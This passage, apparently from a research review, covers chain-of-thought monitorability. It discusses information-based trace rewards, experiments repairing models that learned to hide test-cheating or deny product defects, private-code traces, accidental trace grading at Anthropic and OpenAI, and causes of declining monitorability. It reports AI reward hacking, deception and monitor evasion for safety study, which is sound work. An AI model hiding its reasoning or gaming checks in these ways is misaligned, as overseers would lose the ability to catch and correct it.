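The average improvements were small, at 0.013 with imitation and 0.020 with preference training. Accuracy rose in every configuration on a set of science questions and stayed about the same on a set of logic questions. These results show that greater measured faithfulness need not reduce accuracy, but the researchers scored the traces before training. The tests required too much computation to run on fresh attempts throughout reinforcement learning, so the model had little chance to learn to exploit flaws in the tests.

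Training with a truncation test can have very different effects. FaithMATE included it among the contextual tests used for training, and trace lengths changed little. When Yu, Chen and colleagues used a similar test as a reward during reinforcement learning, Gemma's traces shrank to an average of 350 tokens and acknowledged only 4.8% of the hints that had changed the model's answer.

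## Rewarding traces that carry information about the output

A newer reward compares a trace with the traces from the model's other attempts at the same prompt, rather than with a shortened copy of itself. A trace scores highly if its output is much more likely after it than after the other traces, because it then carries information about what the model went on to do. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, February 2026) introduced this reward to keep traces informative while a model trained on a task. In October, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker, Louizos and Krueger) used it in a separate stage of training that could also repair traces that had already deteriorated.

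### One text with two uses

*Monitorability Is Trainable* treats the trace as a *representation*, an intermediate form of the input that a network learns because it helps with a task. Training leads a model to write traces that help it produce a high-scoring output. A monitor then uses those traces for a different task, such as predicting whether the output will cheat. This reuse, known as *transfer*, works only if the traces preserve the information the monitor needs, which would explain why trace monitoring does well in some settings and badly in others. An output reward does not encourage a model to keep details that matter only to the monitor, and a length penalty discourages it from doing so.

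A developer could reward traces for leading a monitor to the right verdict, but this requires labels showing which outputs contain misbehaviour, and it covers only misbehaviour that the developer anticipated. The developer can instead reward traces for carrying as much information about the output as possible, in the hope that this includes whatever a later monitor needs. The usual measure is the *conditional mutual information* I(O; Z | X), the amount by which seeing the trace Z reduces uncertainty about the output O for someone who already has the prompt X.

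Anwar and colleagues prove that even an ideal monitor gains nothing from the trace if this quantity is zero. A positive value does not guarantee a gain, however. If Y is a property of the output, such as whether it cheats, then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The first term on the right is what the trace reveals about cheating, and the second is everything else it reveals about the output. If a trace determines a program's variable names but reveals nothing about whether the program cheats, the first term is zero. Reading the trace can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)), which depends only on the first term. If that term is 0.02 units, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. Training raises the total, but only experiments can show whether it also raises the first term.

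### How the reward works

For an attempt with trace z and output o, the reward is

r = (1 ÷ |o|) · [ln π(o | x, z) − ln((1 ÷ n) · Σₖ π(o | x, zₖ))]

where |o| is the number of tokens in the output and z₁ to zₙ are the traces from all n attempts at the prompt, including this one. Suppose there are four attempts and the output is the single token "yes". If "yes" has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the other three, the mean is 0.35 and the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83.

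| Probability after own trace | After each of the other three | Mean | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.65 | −1.18 |

In the second row, the model would probably have answered "yes" after any of the traces, so the reward is zero. The third row shows the maximum reward for four attempts, ln 4. In the last row, the output is less likely after its own trace than after the others.

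Suppose a trace describes a general algorithm, but the program that follows only contains the tests' expected answers. If other attempts have similar traces, the program is about as likely after their traces as after its own, so the reward is near zero. If its attempts differ enough from one another, the model could get a higher reward by stating the plan to copy the answers or by writing the program it described. The reward does not depend on whether the program is correct or the plan is honest.

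The calculation needs no labels and no monitor. GRPO already samples several attempts per prompt, so the extra work is scoring every output after every trace, which takes 256 scorings for a group of 16. Because this still rewards the trace, it would violate Mowshowitz's rule against training on anything but the output. The argument for an exception is that the reward isn't based on any particular monitor that the model could learn to evade.

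### Preventing the damage during training

Anwar and colleagues first added the reward to training that was likely to damage the traces. In one environment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote short Python programs and could see two of the three tests for each. It earned a task reward for passing those two tests, even if it did so by copying their expected answers, and a further reward if a monitor reading the trace detected no cheating. The model cheated less for about 400 steps, then resumed cheating and wrote traces that hid it from the monitor, much as OpenAI's coding agent had done.

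With the information reward added, cheating disappeared during training and the monitor stayed accurate. By the end, the monitor was about as accurate as when the team used the true labels to reward traces that led it to the right verdict. A judge model also rated, from 0 to 4, how much of the reasoning needed for the output appeared in the trace. The average rating was 0.81 after training on the task reward alone, 1.67 with the monitor's reward added and 2.60 with the information reward as well.

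The reward worked as well on mathematics problems where a loophole let any negative number pass. It was less effective in translating theorems into the formal language Lean, where a model could pass the automatic check with an empty statement that is trivially true. Cheating became less common there but did not disappear.

### Limits on the repair stage

*Monitorability Is Trainable* drops the task reward and trains on the information reward alone, so it needs other ways to stop the model from changing for the worse. One is to focus on the least informative traces. The method caps rewards at the 75th percentile of each group before normalising. For example, if five traces have rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.5, it lowers the 1.5 to 0.4.

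| Reward | Advantage without the cap | Advantage with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.78 | −1.54 |
| 0.2 | −0.59 | −0.69 |
| 0.3 | −0.39 | +0.17 |
| 0.4 | −0.20 | +1.03 |
| 1.5 | +1.96 | +1.03 |

Without the cap, training mostly makes the one very informative trace more likely, whereas with the cap its strongest effect is to make the worst trace less likely. This suits monitoring because a developer needs to be able to read the traces in which a model is hiding something, and a few traces can be uninformative even when the average is high.

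The method also limits how far the model may change what it does after a given trace. The measure is the χ² divergence between the new and the original probabilities of each output:

χ² = Σ (new − original)² ÷ original

Suppose that after a certain trace the original model writes honest code 80% of the time and cheats 20% of the time. If training changes this to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.04 ÷ 0.8 + 0.04 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25. A change to 40% and 60% gives 1, the loosest limit in the experiments. The limit is stricter in practice than this example suggests, because real outputs have many tokens and changes in wording also count toward it. A controller adjusts the weight of the penalty during training to keep the average divergence near the chosen limit.

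The gradient from the information reward is applied only to the trace tokens, and the gradient from the divergence penalty only to the output tokens. The reward therefore changes which traces the model writes, while the penalty keeps the model's output for a given trace close to what it was at the start of training, even though the same parameters produce both the trace and the output.

The team could instead have limited how much the overall mix of outputs could change. That would have kept the rate of cheating roughly constant, but the meanings of individual traces could still have changed as long as the changes cancelled out. The model could then have raised its score by inventing a private code.

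### Revealing a strategy or replacing it

A model that nearly always writes an innocent trace and then cheats can make its traces more informative in two ways. Under *revelation*, it still cheats but describes the cheat in the trace. Under *replacement*, it reasons and behaves differently, for example by working through the problem and then writing honest code. The limit allows both, since the model can do either by changing which traces it writes while responding to each trace as before.

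Whether training leads to revelation or replacement depends partly on what the starting model can already do. If it writes honest code after some traces, training can make those traces more common. If it never does, shifting it among the traces it already writes cannot produce honest code. Revelation lets a monitor catch more of the cheating that occurs. With replacement, the model cheats less, but the developer has changed its decisions with a reward that does not favor good ones.

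### Repairing traces after length training

The first experiment in *Monitorability Is Trainable* used a length penalty to shorten the traces of GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's larger open model, and then trained the model on the information reward. The penalty applied only when every attempt at a problem was correct. A judge model scored each trace from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed for the answer) and for legibility, and the monitorability rating is the geometric mean of the two scores. The ratings and trace lengths below are for GPQA-Diamond.

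| Model | Median trace | Monitorability rating | Accuracy, GPQA-Diamond | Accuracy, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 881 tokens | 3.794 | 50.4% | 77.9% |
| After length training | 261 tokens | 3.480 | 44.3% | 58.8% |
| After the information reward | 384 tokens | 3.657 | 46.6% | 64.2% |

The second stage recovered 56% of the lost rating and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME problems, which were not among the training questions, it recovered 24% of the lost rating and kept 73% of the savings.

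On one AIME problem, a missing step in the trace led to a wrong answer. The problem asks for the number of solutions in an interval that excludes its endpoints. The shortened trace used a rule that gives ten solutions in every ordinary case, and its answer was 150. The repaired trace included a separate calculation for one case, which gave only nine solutions and led to the correct answer of 149.

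The ratings also rose when Claude and Gemini models did the judging, so the gain doesn't depend on a single judge. But the original loss was small, about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, and the rating does not test whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour. A control that rewarded longer traces, by adding a small bonus per trace token to the task reward, reached a rating of 3.702, slightly higher than the information reward did. In this experiment, the information reward's advantage was that it achieved a similar rating with shorter traces, averaging 515 tokens compared with the control's 754.

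Without the limit on divergence, the average trace grew to 1,931 tokens, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell to 27.4%, and the monitorability rating was lower than with the limit.

### Repairing a model that learned to hide its cheating

For the second experiment, the team trained three Qwen models on the Python tasks against a monitor, as in the February work, and picked the one that cheated most. It cheated in 86.3% of its attempts on new problems, and the monitor flagged 1.4% of those cheats. The team then trained it further with several rewards. The table gives averages over three to five runs for each reward.

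| Further training | Cheats | Honest passes | Cheats flagged | False alarms | Mean trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 53 tokens |
| Information reward | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 237 tokens |
| Length reward | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 233 tokens |
| Information reward, no cap | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% | 182 tokens |
| Information reward, no divergence limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 359 tokens |

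Undetected cheats fell from about 85% of all attempts to 17%. Trace length explains little of this drop, since the length reward produced traces of nearly the same length and the monitor still missed 96% of the cheats. The monitor also missed most of the cheats that remained after the full method.

A developer who checked only the monitor would think the last row was the best result, because its g-mean squared is 0.44, compared with 0.36 for the full method. But without the limit, the model often wrote programs that failed even the tests it could see, and it solved fewer than half as many problems honestly. The result is also sensitive to the size of the limit. The team chose 0.4 before testing on new problems. At 0.5, honest passes averaged only 30% and false alarms 15%, with large differences between runs.

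To separate revelation from replacement, the team swapped traces between models. The original cheating model solved 47.6% of the problems honestly when it continued the repaired models' traces, compared with 12.0% when it continued its own. The repaired models solved 48.2% after the same repaired traces. Nearly all the improvement in honest work therefore came through the text of the trace, which makes this a case of replacement. The original model could already write honest code if something led it to reason properly.

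When the repaired models still cheated, their traces revealed it more often. In one task, converting degrees to radians, the original model gave the correct formula in its trace, but its program returned stored answers for 90 and 60 degrees. A repaired model submitted much the same program, but it wrote in its trace that it would check for those two inputs and return nothing for any others "since we are only handling these specific cases", and the monitor flagged it. Among cheats of the kind the original model used, the monitor flagged 42%, up from 1.4%, so the higher detection rate did not come from a switch to more obvious cheats.

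The traces did not reliably reveal cheating. On a problem that asked for the smallest number in a list, a repaired model wrote a trace about Python's minimum function, then a program that recognised the two test lists. The monitor missed all six cheats on that problem. A separate check compared each trace with its program. The monitor caught 65 of the 88 cheating programs that did what the trace described, and 6 of the 56 that did something else.

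### Denying product defects

The third experiment started from a model that had learned to conceal without any reward on its trace. Following an earlier study by Haskins and colleagues, the team trained GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents about a customer-support assistant. The documents first taught the model to hide product defects from customers, then described a monitor that reads traces for signs of concealment. The resulting model denied a known defect in 55.6% of cases, and a monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. In its traces, the model tended to argue that no public advisory existed, so the proper answer was "no".

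After 700 steps on the information reward, denials fell to 24.5% and the monitor caught 93.1% of them. In its traces, the model now typically noted that internal data confirmed the defect and concluded that the answer was "yes". The average trace length barely changed. A length reward left detection at 38.8%, and many traces became so long and repetitive that the team excluded 27% of the responses. The information-reward figures average only two runs, which differed widely in how often the model still denied defects.

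Dropping the limit helped here, as the denials disappeared and the model disclosed every defect. The limit keeps a model close to its starting behaviour, which is useful if the model already writes competent code but harmful if it habitually lies. A developer who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model will have trouble telling which case applies.

### Predicting unsafe answers

The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model whose traces nobody had deliberately damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, they cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and let the model continue from there. A monitor read the partial trace and predicted whether the answer would be safe. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the monitor's accuracy on safe answers and its accuracy on unsafe ones, so guessing scores 50%.

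| Requests | Original model | Information reward | Length reward | Unsafe answers, before and after the information reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 74.6% | 58.6% | 25.7%, 19.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 31.1%, 22.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 69.8% | 61.4% | 21.9%, 22.8% |

The traces became slightly shorter, so length cannot explain the gains. On SORRY-Bench the monitor improved although the model was no safer, which is evidence that the reward did more than make unsafe answers rarer. One request was for instructions on altering the machine-readable line on a bank cheque. The trained model still answered it unsafely more than half the time, but the monitor was right on 19 of 23 partial traces, compared with 10 of 27 before training.

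Cutting these traces short affected the safety of the answers no more than it had before training, and on HarmBench it affected safety less. The improvement seems to come from removing misleading text. Among partial HarmBench traces that led to safe answers, the share containing a plan to comply with the request fell from 69% before training to 24% after. The new traces describe the decision better but don't influence it more, so a trace can become easier to monitor while remaining partly performative.

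The team searched traces on ethical dilemmas and science questions for stretches that changed the probability of the final answer. The share of traces containing at least one such stretch increased in every comparison, but by no more than 8 percentage points and with wide margins of error. A length reward produced a similar gain on the science questions.

### Copied answers

A trace that states the answer in advance is very informative about the output. After training on the Python tasks, about 35% of traces contained a copy of material from the final program. Deleting the copies reduced the share of cheats the monitor flagged only slightly, from 37.4% to 35.6%. In traces with no copying, the monitor flagged 27.3% of cheats, still far above 1.4%. Copying therefore does not explain most of the gain.

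The reward itself does little to discourage copying. The team calculated it for several versions of the same traces on 50 science questions. The reward per output token was 0.100 for the model's own reasoning, 0.103 for the bare answer, and 0.105 for the reasoning with the answer appended, differences well within the margin of error. The model probably kept reasoning because of its earlier training. If that behavior faded, the reward would not restore it, since it scores all three versions about the same.

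To test what happens when a model knows how its traces earn reward, Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B that the evaluator favoured reasoning that makes the answer predictable. The share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the coverage rating fell from 3.81 to 3.52. With a second prompt that explained the formula and how to exploit it, 26.0% of traces contained repeated copies. The team emphasises that a judge found explicit attempts to game the reward in only about 1% of traces. I find the copying more worrying than that figure, because a model can learn a strategy without stating it in the trace.

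### Private codes

The reward uses the model's own probabilities, so it is just as high for a trace that only the model can understand as for a readable one. Anwar and colleagues created conditions that favour such traces by rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model for solving simple equations while leading a monitor to predict a wrong answer. Without the information reward, the model left out steps. The monitor rejected almost every trace, but the model still solved nearly 60% of the equations.

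Adding the information reward produced three outcomes in five runs. In one run, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and wrote out its full working. In three, it included more steps but sometimes inserted mistakes, which it ignored when giving its answer. In the last, it developed a heavily encoded trace with by far the highest information score. That model could no longer solve the equations, but a more capable model might be able to solve them while encoding its trace. The paper acknowledges that the reward does not discourage private codes. It suggests calculating the score with another model's probabilities, which would be low if that model could not follow the trace.

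The divergence limit in *Monitorability Is Trainable* addresses part of the problem by discouraging the model from giving an existing trace a new meaning. The paper's gains also appeared with outside monitors and judges, which a private code would not have helped. But the limit measures change from the starting model, so it would protect any code that earlier training had already created.

A model trained on its traces might also learn to control them, and so to hide things on request. The team tested whether models could obey instructions restricting what their traces contain. After adjusting for length, the original GPT-OSS-120B complied 3.2% of the time, the shortened model 6.1%, and the repaired one 6.0% or 7.0%, depending on the limit. The repair added little control, but it did not remove the control that had come with length training.

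### Larger models and further training

The coding and safety results come from models with 7 billion parameters, and the other results come mostly from GPT-OSS-120B. The team tried to recreate the product-defect experiment with two other models, of 32 and 70 billion parameters, but one never learned to hide its reasoning and the other never learned to deceive, so that result comes from a single model. Each task involves one trace and one output. An agent that works for hours would produce many traces and outputs, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* notes that sampling and scoring the alternatives would take increasing amounts of compute.

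Nobody has yet shown that the gains survive further training. A developer who repaired a model's traces and then resumed training with a length penalty or a monitor's reward would restore the pressure that caused the damage. The February experiments suggest keeping the information reward throughout training, since it remained effective despite a monitor's reward for 1,500 steps on the Python tasks. This would require extra scoring throughout, and the information reward would compete somewhat with the task reward.

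More capable models could also weaken the method. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more intelligent, partly because better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. When a model would give the same answer after any of its traces, the information reward is close to zero for all of them, as in the second row of the "yes" example. Normalising within the group would then magnify any small differences that remained, including chance differences in wording.

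## Accidental grading of traces at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally exposed reasoning traces to graders while training models they later released. Because these trace rewards were unintended, the companies had to work out afterwards how strong the pressure on the traces had been and whether it had done any damage.

### Claude Opus 4

The first case emerged in 2025, when Anthropic asked METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, to review a draft report. The draft argued that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the model had never received a negative reward for reasoning about deception, reward hacking or other misbehaviour in its trace. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first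 indicated that the training pressure on traces was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

In the final version, Anthropic (2025) acknowledges that training probably discouraged Opus 4 and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, from revealing harmful information in their traces. The company had no strict policy against such pressure, and internal miscommunications about it became clear only when METR asked. Part of the mistake with Opus 4 was therefore that Anthropic misunderstood its own training.

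The correction weakened Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed with the argument, but pointed out that leaving a misaligned goal out of the trace may take no complex reasoning, especially if training has pushed the model to do so. METR also questioned some evidence about reward hacking. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 against the hacks it caught, and mentions of hacking in the traces had fallen at the same rate as detected hacks in the code. METR replied that nobody knows what rates to expect from a model learning to hide its hacking. Fewer mentions could mean less hacking or, as with OpenAI's coding agent, better concealment. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

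### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic moved away from this kind of pressure with its next models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but technical errors brought it back in Opus 4.6. The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. The safety research group Redwood Research describes it in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

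The other error was far larger. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that reward code had access to the traces in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

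The 8% is an upper limit on the share of episodes in which this error let the trace affect the reward, because reward code with access to a trace does not necessarily use it. For example, a program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total gives the same score whatever the trace contains. But in some cases the code passed the trace to a preference model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer, which might give a lower score to a trace that mentions cutting a corner.

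Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at reasoning opaquely or keeping secrets. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, its performance did not suffer, so it was not relying on a private code on those problems. In another of its tests, SHADE-Arena, a model must complete both an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. With long traces, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change in the model's control over its trace. Mythos Preview is also much more capable than its predecessors, so the comparison cannot show whether the error contributed.

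Even without the error, other parts of training would have affected Mythos Preview's reasoning trace. Early in training, the model imitated transcripts from older Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. Some models at the start of that chain had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also filtered some of the imitation data with tools that could read the traces.

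### OpenAI's investigation

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had received reasoning traces during the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, several Instant models and two mini models. These graders were language models that read a record of each attempt and scored it, and the scores fed into the reward. OpenAI found the problem when it built a system to detect trace grading automatically and ran it on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

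OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Its staff shared a draft of their findings with Redwood Research, which assessed the evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

OpenAI compared graders that could see the trace with graders that could not. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the trace but had slightly different prompts, so seeing the trace made no more measurable difference than a small change in the prompt.

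OpenAI also tracked the monitorability score from *Monitoring Monitorability* through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. This tracking alone could miss a loss, because the score would not change if trace grading lowered it by 0.05 while the rest of the training raised it by 0.05. To check for this, OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant for comparison and found that trace grading had no effect on the score. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

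Finally, OpenAI graded traces on purpose to see how much grading it takes to change them. The training in these experiments was not enough to change any of the several properties tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. All but one of the experiments graded more samples than the accident had affected in any released model.

### How a rare penalty could go unnoticed

Redwood Research accepts that this evidence rules out a large, obvious effect. Its main concern is a penalty that applies very rarely. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and that the grader lowered the reward for those attempts and no others. The share of all attempts penalised would be

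1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review prints a figure ten times larger, which would be correct if the trace had changed 1% of the grader's scores, a possibility it considers separately.) Over a long training run, the model could learn to stop mentioning those goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same.

The comparison of graders would probably miss such a penalty. Two graders without the trace might disagree on 3% of attempts because their prompts differ, according to a guess in the review. A penalty on 0.1% of attempts would raise that to at most 3.1%. Detecting the difference with reasonable confidence would require comparing about 230,000 attempts for each pair of graders, because of chance variation alone. Even then, a slight difference in the prompts' wording could be the cause.

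The monitorability score would hardly change either. If the monitor that scored 0.72 in the earlier example missed one more misbehaving run in every thousand, its score would be 0.719. Many of the tests behind the score also measure something else, such as whether a hint influenced the answer. The penalty that Guan and colleagues tried on three topics likewise barely changed the results of these tests.

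The reviewer suggests that OpenAI publish the average difference between the rewards from graders that see the trace and graders that don't, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. This would measure how much the reward depended on the trace overall, but a penalty confined to one trace in a thousand would also have little effect on this average. A more direct test would be to add an admission of a misaligned goal to existing traces, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the grader's score falls.

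If the model did learn to omit such admissions, a monitor could probably still catch it planning a damaging action, because the model would still need its trace to work out the plan. But the developer would lose remarks that reveal the model's goals before it acts on them. Subtle misbehaviour that needs little planning might also escape notice, and the underlying goals could pass to later models trained on the affected model's outputs. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or of something similarly worrying.

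### How much weak pressure is too much

A penalty on 1.5 attempts in 100,000 would be negligible in a small experiment, but companies train their leading models on far more attempts. The Redwood review guesses that the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the 1.5% applies to all of them, the affected grader scored attempts containing 150 billion tokens. A penalty on 0.1% of those would cover 150 million tokens, and one on 1% would cover 1.5 billion.

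The reviewer thinks even this small fraction plausibly exceeds the total training in almost all research on how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. That comparison uses the misprinted figure, so it is less certain for the 0.1% example. For commercial reasons, OpenAI does not publish the real scale of its training.

To compare weak and strong influences of the trace on reward, the reviewer assumes that the effect of training on the traces is proportional to the strength of the influence. If the variation in reward caused by the trace has a standard deviation one ten-thousandth that of the whole reward, training on N attempts would change the traces about as much as training on N ÷ 10,000 attempts whose reward depended only on the trace. This follows from the basic policy gradient when each training step is small. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against the assumption,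 but suspects that the companies' own researchers know much more.

Even with a proportional rule, how fast a rare admission disappears depends on how the model learns from rare examples. Let p be the share of traces that contain an admission, s the share of attempts whose grader sees the trace, and δ the penalty. In the simple model of training used for the coding agent,

p(t) ≈ p(0) · exp(−sδt)

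when p is small. A rare admission then declines by the same percentage as a more common one would. With a penalty of 0.5 on every admission (s = 1), admissions become ten times rarer by about time 5. If the grader sees only 1.5% of traces, the same decline takes until about time 307. A short training run would end long before that, but a very long one might not. Meanwhile, with admissions in 0.1% of traces, the penalty lowers the average reward for the graded attempts by at most 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005.

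A different assumption gives a very different answer. Suppose that each penalised example reduces the odds of an admission by a fixed percentage. Rare admissions then give the model few examples to learn from, and fewer still as they decline:

dp/dt ≈ −sδp²

With the same numbers and a starting rate of 0.1%, admissions would take until about time 1.2 million to become ten times rarer, which is nearly 4,000 times as long. A real model might learn faster because it can generalise. For example, penalties for admitting that it cut a corner might also make it less likely to mention worse motives.

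Developers therefore can't use either formula to identify a safe amount of pressure, and they need experiments on the kinds of statements they care about. The reviewer finds OpenAI's trace-grading experiments compelling for the properties they tested, but expects different properties to change at different speeds. A grader can reward a confident tone in almost any trace but can penalise an admission only when one appears. The reviewer asks OpenAI to run similar experiments on properties closer to rare mentions of misaligned tendencies.

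### Why the reviewer mostly agreed

Despite these objections, the reviewer writes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the trace grading would otherwise have caused. Before the investigation, an effect as large as the one Baker and colleagues saw in the coding agent was a real possibility, and OpenAI's evidence counts strongly against an effect that large.

The remaining danger exists only if the model had something worrying to admit, admitted it often enough for training to act on, and was penalised for it by the grader, and if neither OpenAI's staff nor their automated monitors noticed the admissions. The reviewer thinks the staff and monitors may well have read enough attempts to spot misaligned goals in 0.1% of traces, though perhaps not enough to spot the disappearance of something milder. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered the rare-penalty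 scenario unlikely, but could not share their reasons.

The reviewer's agreement therefore depends on some trust in OpenAI. The reviewer would find the case very reasonable if given the benefit of the doubt, somewhat weaker if every claim for which OpenAI gives no evidence were ignored, and not at all convincing if OpenAI had selected evidence to reassure its readers.

Other influences on the traces may also matter more than the accidental grading did. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones, and rewards on outputs can change traces too. The reviewer therefore warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on trace grading. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood makes a similar judgement about Anthropic in the earlier Redwood post. He thinks Claude models put considerably less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's models do, and that this is largely due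 to Anthropic's training but not mainly to the accidental exposures.

### Finding the errors sooner

Redwood Research is more critical of Anthropic's procedures than of the likely damage. It argues that the small error in Opus 4.6 should have led the company to rework its process, and that someone could have found the large one by reading the exact input to the reward code for 100 random samples. Simple probability supports this. If a fraction f of samples is affected, the chance of finding at least one among n random samples is

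1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Incident | Share affected | Chance of detection with 100 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | about 8% | over 99.9% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Smaller error in Opus 4.6 | under 0.01% | under 1% | about 30,000 or more |

These figures assume that the checker knows the grader should not see the trace. The miscommunication over Opus 4 suggests that this was not always clear at Anthropic. A representative sample is also harder to draw before training begins, although a check after Opus 4.6 could still have protected Mythos Preview. Random checks are a poor way to find the smallest error, and Redwood suggests looking especially closely at influential parts of training, such as the end.

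Redwood also proposes an automated test in which a program changes only the trace of an attempt and checks whether the reward changes by more than its usual random variation. This would distinguish reward code that uses the trace from code that only receives it, which the 8% figure does not do. However, the test could miss a grader that reacts only to rare statements, unless some of the changes added such statements.

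Redwood estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable check for new training tasks should have taken a couple of weeks. Redwood also speculates that the error happened because many teams were building training tasks in parallel, each able to make the same mistake, and nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

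Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic's case that its models are safe does not rely heavily on readable traces, so protecting them was not a top priority. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's trace gives a complete account of its reasoning. Redwood worries more that similar carelessness could affect safeguards that do matter to the company's case. For example, a developer might accidentally train on its own safety tests and then trust the results. Such mistakes could become more common as AI systems do more of the development work.

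The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of this pressure, because its models would describe their intention to misbehave. OpenAI disclosed its accidental grading afterwards. Outsiders evidently could not tell from candid traces alone whether a company had graded them.

After Redwood's first comments, OpenAI updated its post to answer the reviewer's most important questions, and its detection system may prevent the same mistake in future training. Anthropic changed its practice after Opus 4, but the errors in Opus 4.6 showed that a company that decides not to grade traces also needs a way to check that every training task follows that decision. In its 2026 report, Anthropic concedes that its errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security reflect a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable models. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk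 report for Opus 4.6 and recommended investigating obfuscated misaligned reasoning more deeply.

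## Traces that become less informative without any trace reward

A model's traces can become less useful even if its developer keeps every grader from seeing them. OpenAI has committed to putting no direct training pressure on the traces of its leading models. In December 2025, it found no sign that reinforcement learning, at the scale it then used, was making models harder to monitor. But when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

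In November 2026, a team at OpenAI examined possible causes across a model's development, from pretraining (the first stage, when it learns to predict ordinary text) to reinforcement learning.

### Reasoning without a written trace

The team studied monitorability indirectly, through two abilities. *No-trace ability* is how well a model solves problems when it answers without writing a trace. *Trace control* is how well it can shape its trace on request, for example by avoiding a certain word. A model with high no-trace ability can work out a harmful plan without leaving any text for a monitor to read. A model with high trace control may still need to write, but it could choose words that don't alert the monitor.

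No-trace ability improved as base models got better at predicting text. The usual measure of prediction is *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ N) · Σᵢ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

where N is the number of tokens in the text. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. One plausible reason for the link is that some text is predictable only to a reader who can do the work behind it. After "17 × 24 =", the next characters are "408", and the page shows no working. A model that can multiply internally will predict such text better.

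draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers evidence for the same correlation and urges all leading developers to publish their own figures. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and to have learned from more data, so the correlation doesn't identify the exact cause. But pretraining involves no rewards, so a rule against trace rewards cannot prevent this loss.

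Some architectural changes also improved no-trace ability. A *looped* Transformer runs the same text through some of its layers several times, so it is less limited by having a fixed number of layers. A 60-layer model that runs all its layers twice, for example, can do 120 layers' worth of processing per token. As draganover notes, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra uses such a design. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI does not think the design explains much of Astra's decline.

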